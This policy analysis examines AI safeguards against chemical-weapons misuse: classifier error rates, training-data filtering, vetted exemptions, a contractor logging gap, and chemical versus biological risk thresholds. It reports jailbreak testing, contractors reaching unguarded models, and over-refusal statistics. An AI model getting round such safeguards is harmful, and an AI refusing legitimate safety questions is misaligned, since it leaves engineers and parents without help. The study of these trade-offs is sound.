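A rule about steps suits nerve agents, because making one is a long technical project that few people have a peaceful reason to attempt. With chlorine, a manufacturer has already done the chemistry, and the remaining knowledge is about storage, transport and exposure, which safety staff study. The rule therefore detects very little, and a developer who widens it to cover those subjects blocks the engineer and the planner again.

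A developer can also have the model refuse any chemical help to users who say they want to hurt people. This rule barely affects ordinary users and works for chlorine as well as for sarin, but it only stops people who state their intent. To stop others, a developer has to rely partly on barriers outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about biology, where it wants society-wide measures to complement the technical ones. For industrial chemicals, these would include guarded sites and suppliers who check their customers.

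### Training the model to refuse

Developers train the model itself to follow the rules and decline certain requests without any outside program. A trained model can also give only part of an answer, telling the parent to leave the room, get fresh air and call a poison-control centre while leaving out chemistry the parent doesn't need. A classifier that blocks a reply usually blocks the helpful part too.

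Trained refusals are uneven, however, as Shanghai AI Lab's tests of GPT-4o showed. They are also fairly weak against people who set out to defeat them. For its 2025 study, Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts designed to get around safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these prompts without classifiers and more than 95% with classifiers.

To build those classifiers, Anthropic had Claude write many example requests and answers for each category in the constitution, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic added translations and other variations, then trained the classifiers on the results and on a set of harmless requests from a contractor. The harmless examples are important because if chlorine appeared only in forbidden requests, the classifiers would probably learn to block the word.

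### Ten million messages

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 10 million chemistry messages are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. It would then block about 50,000 legitimate messages along with about 10 malicious ones.

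| | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 9,999,990 | 10 |
| Messages blocked | About 50,000 | About 10 |
| Share of all blocked messages | 99.98% | 0.02% |

In this example, about one blocked message in 5,000 is malicious, so a blocked user is almost certainly an engineer, a student or a parent. The 99% does not mean that a blocked user is almost certainly dangerous. If a company banned every account its classifier flagged, almost all of those accounts would belong to ordinary customers.

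Improving the classifier's catch rate barely changes these numbers. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would stop roughly one more malicious message for every 110 million messages sent. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.05% would give answers to 45,000 more people.

Staff also cannot easily pick out the mistakes by hand. Reading all the blocked messages at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year of one person's work, and the parent needs an answer now.

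Blocking 50,000 people may still be worthwhile, depending on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Suppose each wrongly blocked user spends ten minutes looking elsewhere, or about 8,300 hours in total. If answering a malicious message would add a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that injures 500 people, blocking ten such messages prevents 0.5 injuries on average. Many people would accept 8,300 hours of inconvenience for that reduction in injuries.

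Suppose instead that the messages ask only for facts from a safety data sheet, so the added chance is a thousand times smaller. Blocking them causes the same inconvenience but prevents only 0.0005 expected casualties, and some of the blocked users will need the safety advice. A developer can therefore justify a high rate of wrongful blocks much more easily for requests for help with a nerve agent than for questions about exposure limits, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

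### Published error rates

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic's first prototype classifier, built to block scientific knowledge related to CBRN weapons, resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries to be practical. The version Anthropic described in February 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

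In January 2026 Anthropic reported a rate of 0.05% for a newer system, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the invented example would have about 5,000 wrongful blocks instead of 50,000. If the classifier still caught 99% of malicious messages, one blocked message in 500 would be malicious.

Much of the improvement came from checking in two stages. The first check uses signals from inside the model, takes little compute, and screens every exchange. Only the exchanges it flags go to a more accurate classifier, which takes more compute and evaluates the user's message and the model's answer together. If the first check flags 5% of legitimate messages and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the overall rate of wrongly blocked messages is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. The first check can flag harmless mentions of chlorine because a flag alone doesn't cause a refusal.

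Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found only one high-risk vulnerability. The system increased the computation required by only about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version.

But 0.05% is an average over everything people ask Claude about, most of which isn't chemistry. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the traffic and all the wrongful blocks fall there. The rate for chemistry questions would then be 5%, and an engineer who asked 200 of them a year would have about ten wrongly blocked. The true rate is probably lower, since some mistakes fall on other subjects, but we can't calculate it from the published average. An error rate for industrial chemistry alone would be far more useful to a water company.

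The rate also depends on how much the developer wants to block. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in 2025, it described the target as "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". A year later it launched Fable 5 with a much broader biology classifier. Anthropic expected many false positives, but said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

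For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users should now get more help with symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Anthropic still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use ones. Blocks reportedly fell by 85%, but how many remain depends on the original rate. If the original classifier had blocked 20% of biology questions, the new one would still block 3%.

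A block on Fable 5 is milder than a refusal, because the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. Mistaken blocks therefore do much less harm to most people. A less capable model can still answer a parent's question about a bathroom smell or explain exposure limits well. The harm falls mainly on specialists. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, which they could not have done without toxicology.

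### Removing knowledge from the model

A classifier hides the knowledge in a model. Developers can also try to keep that knowledge out by removing documents from the training data, or try to erase it after training, which researchers call unlearning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the first approach on knowledge related to biological threats. As in the two-stage check on conversations, a blocklist first flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then reviewed only those documents, so that ordinary biology could stay in the training data. Models trained on the filtered data scored much lower on tests of the target subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and about the same on unrelated subjects.

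That is encouraging for biology, but unrelated subjects are the easiest to preserve. The harmless knowledge most at risk is closely related to the dangerous knowledge being removed. For chlorine, the two are often in the same document, since an accident report explains both how the gas hurt people and how to prevent another accident. Removing such reports might produce a model that wrongly reassures a parent that chlorine fumes are harmless. Han and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake, which no classifier would catch because the false reassurance contains no dangerous information.

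A filtered model can still read a safety data sheet that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. This reduces both the harm filtering does to ordinary users and the protection it provides, and filtering would provide little protection where a chemical is thoroughly documented in public sources.

Filtering is also difficult to undo for one customer. A developer can switch off a classifier for a hospital, but it would have to train the model further to restore knowledge that was filtered out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers confine dual-use knowledge to a small part of the model during training. They can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with that part removed.

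This works best where the dangerous knowledge forms a fairly separate body, such as the details of particular viruses. It is harder to see which part of a model a developer would cut out to remove knowledge of how to misuse chlorine but keep knowledge of how to use it safely. The method also can't guarantee that the knowledge stays out of a model that people can download and retrain. The same study measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability in protein models of several sizes, trained on data with different levels of filtering. It also cites work on small language models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. If that pattern holds for much larger models, filtering will become more useful for nerve agents and more harmful wherever it removes safety knowledge by mistake.

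### Who gets an exemption

Exemptions let a developer keep a broad filter for the public and relax it for people it has checked. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it manually vets users before exempting them from its classifiers. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* works similarly. Before approving an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and how the institution plans to use the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

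Vetting lets a developer judge a customer using evidence that isn't available to a classifier, rather than guess from one message. An institution can keep records, train its staff and dismiss someone who breaks the rules. The institution may itself be the concern, as with the military research institute in Anthropic's first biological case, but a developer can at least investigate it.

People without an institution lose out. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but it restricts its programme to select organisations that already have service agreements, and they apply through an account representative. A student whose university has no agreement can't apply, and neither can an independent toxicologist. A start-up may have excellent chemists but no security department to describe on the application form.

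The paperwork is also a greater burden for small applicants. Suppose an application takes 60 hours. That is less than two minutes per scientist at a drug company with 2,000 scientists, but half a week per scientist at a firm with three. If the unrestricted model is much better than the public one, the large company gains an advantage that has nothing to do with the quality or safety of its research.

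These programmes are for the life sciences, so they suit industrial chemistry badly even when the applicant is large. A waterworks or a county emergency office, for example, is not an obvious candidate. Most of their questions need no exemption if the public rules are sensible, because the answers are already in handbooks. A developer that answers such questions for everyone can reserve vetting for the much smaller group whose work requires detailed help with dangerous chemistry. It could also let universities or professional bodies vouch for their members, which would open the programme to some students and independent researchers but make the developer depend on someone else's checks.

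### Harmless pieces and missing filters

A person can spread a project over many questions, each harmless when read alone. A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time may miss the purpose of the project. One that evaluates the whole conversation is more likely to detect it, but will also encounter many long, detailed conversations with engineers, because people use chatbots that way at work.

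Monitoring can make up for some of this. Staff or software can review past conversations, look for patterns over weeks and ban an account later. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the biological misuse it reported in September 2026. This counts in favour of monitoring, especially since the classifiers had let most of the toxin work through. But monitoring requires records, and for almost a year Anthropic's system did not pass on records of some of its traffic.

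The contractors who rated Anthropic's models were in effect exempt from its biological classifiers, though nobody had decided to exempt them. According to The Next Web, a setting turned off both the classifiers and the logging for later review of the contractors' work until April 2026. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside companies had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many of those companies could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers described in CB-1.

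When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors and its own teams had written on the platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen tests. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

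The result is reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, and a model had picked out most of them. It is also what we would expect if almost nobody is malicious. In that case a filter can be off for months without visible harm, so the lack of harm won't alert anyone that it is off.

A gap in coverage can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier catches 99% of the malicious messages it sees but runs on only 99% of the traffic, it catches about 98% overall, so about twice as many get through as with full coverage. The loss is larger if attackers are more common in the uncovered traffic, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal this loss.

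Anthropic has since corrected its February assessment, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and raised its rating of the past risk from its models from very low to low. It says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps exist. In April 2026, it learned from an outside tip of a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

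## Whether chemical weapons belong in the same threshold as pandemics

The classifiers that Anthropic failed to run on its contractors' chats were for biological weapons, although the corresponding threshold, CB-1, also covers chemical weapons. The largest developers put both kinds of weapon in one threshold but focus mostly on pathogens. Critics say this neglects chemical weapons. Others reply that the focus is justified because a pandemic would be much worse than a chemical attack.

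### Three designs

| Design | How it treats chemical weapons | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | One threshold covers chemical and biological weapons, and sometimes radiological and nuclear ones | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Separate | Chemical weapons get their own test result or rating | Shanghai AI Lab, Reflection and the researchers in Amazon's trial |
| Left out | At most, ordinary usage rules apply | Magic and G42 in their policies, and Anthropic in its June 2026 proposal for legislation |

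Anthropic's joint threshold covers help with "chemical and/or biological weapons", so a model could cross it on chemistry alone. In practice, the result depends on what the developer tests. In February 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under lighter safeguards than Claude Opus 4.6, and its published comparison of the two models included only biology tests. A model weak in biology but strong in chemistry could get the lighter safeguards by mistake. Amazon's trial, in which one model taught chemistry much better than biology, suggests such a model could exist.

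The joint threshold has a practical advantage. Once a model crosses it because of its biological capabilities, the developer must also guard against chemical misuse, without first proving anything about the model's chemical capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models this way, so a separate chemical threshold would hardly change whether those models have safeguards. It would matter more for smaller models that stay below the biological threshold.

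Separate ratings make thin evidence easier to see. Anyone who reads Reflection's chemical rating for Beam, for example, can find out that it rested on one multiple-choice test. In a joint rating, a long list of biological results can make the chemical evidence look stronger than it is. The drawback of separate ratings is that a developer needs a second set of experts and trials.

Leaving chemicals out of the threshold removes the duty to measure a model's chemical ability and to strengthen safeguards as that ability grows, but it doesn't permit misuse. Anthropic's usage policy bans help with chemical weapons even for its weaker models, and the company trains those models to refuse such requests.

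### Why Anthropic ranks chemicals lower

In its February 2026 Risk Report, written after consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and an industry workshop, Anthropic gives priority, "for the time being", to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It argues that one such attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is large even if few people try. It also argues that people struggle to make biological weapons because they lack knowledge and skill, which AI can supply, so AI would account for more of the harm. A chemical attacker, by contrast, would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to notice before then.

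The point about scale is sound, since a pathogen can multiply and a chemical cannot.

The point about detection is weaker. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin in Matsumoto nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, and the Japanese police did not stop the second attack. They did arrest the cult's leaders after Tokyo, and the group never came close to killing thousands, which roughly fits Anthropic's argument. Detection after a first attack can keep a campaign from reaching the scale of a pandemic, but the first attack alone may have enough victims to meet California's definition.

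Elsewhere in the same chapter, Anthropic says it takes chemical and biological attacks seriously partly because they may come without early warning. The two statements are compatible if a single attack can come without warning but a long series cannot. Together, they support ranking chemical weapons second but give little reason to drop them.

A footnote raises a different difficulty. Anthropic used to assess all CBRN weapons but narrowed its analysis to chemical and biological ones because, it says, knowledge speeds up their development much more. Radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials. That is a useful test, but it splits the chemical category down the middle. Someone who wants a nerve agent lacks knowledge as well as ingredients. With chlorine, the manufacturer has supplied the knowledge, and the main barrier is access to the material, so by Anthropic's own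 test chlorine resembles a radiological source more than it resembles a virus. (Amazon's trial fits the test badly, since the only material uplift it confirmed was radiological.)

### One policy, two scales and a proposal for law

Anthropic did not adopt this ranking in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In July 2026, both thresholds in the policy still mentioned chemical weapons, although the higher one required harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

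Anthropic had already used two scales when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. It asked its experts to consider biological events significantly worse than COVID-19 and chemical events with more than 3,000 casualties. Anthropic cites one estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19, so the biological scale starts more than 2,000 times higher. Using two scales is sensible, because a single one would either exclude every plausible chemical attack or count small outbreaks as catastrophes. But the policy uses the phrase "catastrophic damages" for both, and readers have to find the system card to learn that it has two meanings.

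In June, Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. The framework lists four risks:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

Anthropic describes these as risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of advanced AI soon. It expects lawmakers may need to adjust the list.

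Most of the proposed duties apply only to the four listed risks. Large developers would have to test their models for each one, publish the results, report on them at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to check. Under one enforcement option, an agency could act against a developer whose models posed a significant risk in a listed category. A developer could therefore comply with all these duties without testing its models' chemical capabilities.

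The same proposal recommends defining "catastrophic risk" in line with California's Senate Bill 53, which does include chemical weapons. Developers would also have to report harm from any catastrophic risk. So if a model helped with a chemical attack that hurt enough people, its developer would apparently have 15 days to tell the government, even though no rule had required it to check for that danger beforehand.

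The difference between the policy and the proposal can reasonably be defended. A company can cover more than it thinks strictly necessary in a voluntary policy, while a law imposes costs on everyone and is easier to pass if it is short. Anthropic also wants Congress to preempt state laws only if it adopts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework. However, a federal law covering only the four listed risks might meet that condition. If it also took over catastrophic-risk testing, it might displace state rules that mention chemicals while covering less than Anthropic's own policy.

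Later documents have not settled the question. The August 2026 Risk Report kept chemical and biological weapons together, and Mowshowitz titled that section of his commentary "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". He agrees with the emphasis on biological weapons, calling a chemical attack terrible but a much smaller threat than a pandemic.

In September, Anthropic again applied both joint thresholds to Claude Mythos 5.1. All of the automated tests were in biology, and the evidence on chemistry came from experts who tried the model and graded its help. Two of the three chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a grade of 3 out of 4, and the third gave it 0. The median grade in biology was 2. The chemistry grades are too few and too varied to show whether the model is more dangerous in chemistry than in biology.

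That month, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) sorted the misuse the company had disrupted into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none for chemical misuse. Anthropic may have found no chemical cases or filed them elsewhere. Two of the five biological cases it published concerned toxins, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers.

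### The case that chemical risk is neglected

Weapons specialists have objected to the emphasis on pandemics. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for Time, that developers and their advisers have concentrated on one scenario, a lone terrorist with a virus. They think this focus leaves more probable threats underexamined, among them chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, and draws attention away from states and organised groups.

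Their argument about testing is the easiest to check, and Anthropic's record supports it. They write that making and using sarin involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a test about pandemics cannot replace one about chemical weapons. The newsletter osint4cbrne made much the same complaint. Over a dozen experts took part in the biological exercise for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic had two for chemistry. Anthropic also has a standing programme that pays up to $45,000 to people who find ways around its classifiers. The programme had more than 100 active participants a month in February, and it used eight test questions, all of them biological. Anthropic therefore has much better evidence about its biological safeguards than about its chemical ones.

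The dispute covers nerve agents such as sarin as well as chlorine. If AI lowers the knowledge barrier for viruses, it may lower it for nerve agents too, since those also require long and difficult technical work. Anthropic accepts this and says its main chemical worry is a model that helps a determined person through many failure-prone steps. This doesn't mean the barrier has already fallen, and Amazon's trial did not show that it had.

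Hersman and Nelson also warn that a safety system designed to react only to an apocalypse will miss the signs that come before one. They suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later, but they give no example. Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons, but in the opposite order, failing with biological agents before it used sarin. One cult is weak evidence for a pattern in either direction, though it shows that interest in one kind of weapon can accompany interest in the other.

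A warning sign is a reason to monitor for chemical plots, which a developer could do without putting chemistry under the same restrictions as virology. Anthropic's argument depends on someone monitoring, because smaller attacks offer chances for detection only if police, suppliers or AI companies are looking for them.

Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies have pulled back from some commitments partly because they lack classified information about who is seeking which weapons. Governments don't see what users ask the models. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances work with both kinds of information. Anthropic set a partial precedent when it left nuclear weapons out of its risk report while working with the US Department of Energy to assess them. A similar arrangement for chemical weapons would make it easier to defend excluding them from the top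 tier, because someone with access to the evidence would still be assessing them.

### What the ranking depends on

Much of the disagreement comes from how many deaths each side has in mind. Under California's figure of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, chemical weapons clearly count as catastrophic. Other definitions start far higher, such as the one used in a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. It defined an AI catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 researchers surveyed put the chance of one by 2030 at 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk.

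That category includes help with both chemical and biological weapons. No terrorist chemical attack has killed anywhere near a million people, so the 12% probably reflects other weapons almost entirely. Quoting it as an estimate of chemical risk would be a mistake.

Chemical attacks are smaller in scale than pandemics, but in principle they could cause as many expected deaths if they were frequent enough. Rough estimates for pandemics give a sense of how many deaths that would be. Righetti estimated that AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The reviewers of that work expected AI to add about 6,000. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report treats a 1-in-50 chance per decade of a catastrophe from novel weapons as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. If such a catastrophe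 killed ten million people, around the middle of the range for COVID-19, those chances would mean 20,000 and 50 expected deaths a year.

The last two columns show how many chemical attacks would cause the same number of deaths. The smaller attack is the size of the one in Douma.

| Estimate of biological or novel-weapon risk | Expected deaths a year | Attacks killing 43 people | Attacks killing 3,000 people |
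|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, deaths added by AI | 12,000 | About 280 a year | 4 a year |
| Righetti's reviewers, deaths added by AI | 6,000 | About 140 a year | 2 a year |
| Anthropic, high estimate for novel weapons | 20,000 | About 465 a year | About 7 a year |
| Anthropic, low estimate for novel weapons | 50 | About 1 a year | 1 every 60 years |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two cover only the risk AI adds and the others cover the whole risk. Still, in three of the four rows, chemical attacks would have to become far more common than they have ever been outside war. Anthropic's ranking looks right unless the true risk is near the bottom of its own range, and Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low.

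On the low estimate, however, one attack like Douma each year would do about as much harm. Hersman and Nelson don't say how likely chemical attacks are, so their case for rebalancing can't be checked against these figures. They are right that the more probable threat deserves attention, but it must be far more probable than a pandemic to outweigh one.

A lesser danger can still deserve a safeguard if the safeguard imposes little burden, as a block on detailed help with nerve agents does. For industrial chemicals, guards and supplier checks probably prevent more attacks than a model's refusal would. But Hersman and Nelson point out that AI might help people evade export controls and conceal their activities, so a developer cannot assume that physical controls will hold whatever its model does. The developer therefore has a reason to make its model refuse help with evading those controls. Such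 a rule would affect almost no questions about chemistry and few honest buyers.

### Treating industrial chemicals apart

One option is to divide chemical weapons by substance. A capability threshold would still cover agents made mainly as weapons, such as sarin, with tests specific to them, while ordinary usage rules and monitoring would cover toxic industrial chemicals such as chlorine. In April 2026, Anthropic's chemistry classifiers roughly followed this division, but its capability threshold did not.

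Using a capability threshold for nerve agents and usage rules for industrial chemicals would fit what AI is likely to contribute. A capability threshold tests whether a model supplies expertise that people otherwise lack, which is a meaningful test for nerve agents. Anthropic built its CB-1 safeguards around a biological project that takes months, in which a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks. Making a nerve agent fits that description fairly well, but handling a product that a factory has already made does not. Moving industrial chemicals to usage rules would also spare water engineers from a strict filter.

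Differences in harm don't match differences in uplift. The chlorine in Douma killed three times as many people as the sarin in Tokyo. Moving chlorine to a lower tier because it is "only" an industrial chemical would understate its danger, even if the judgment about uplift were correct. SB 53 would also still cover it.

Some substances, such as phosgene, are both industrial chemicals and chemical weapons, and industrial chemicals are ingredients of many purpose-made agents. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a workable starting list for the stricter tier, although a developer would have to add close chemical relatives that treaty members have not yet listed. The developer would also have to consider the whole conversation, since someone trying to make a listed agent may mention only its ordinary ingredients.

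The assumption that AI adds little to the danger of industrial chemicals also needs testing, and Amazon's trial did not test it. It could become false as models place orders and operate equipment for their users. If developers took industrial chemicals out of the threshold and stopped testing for them, they would have no way to find out when this had happened.
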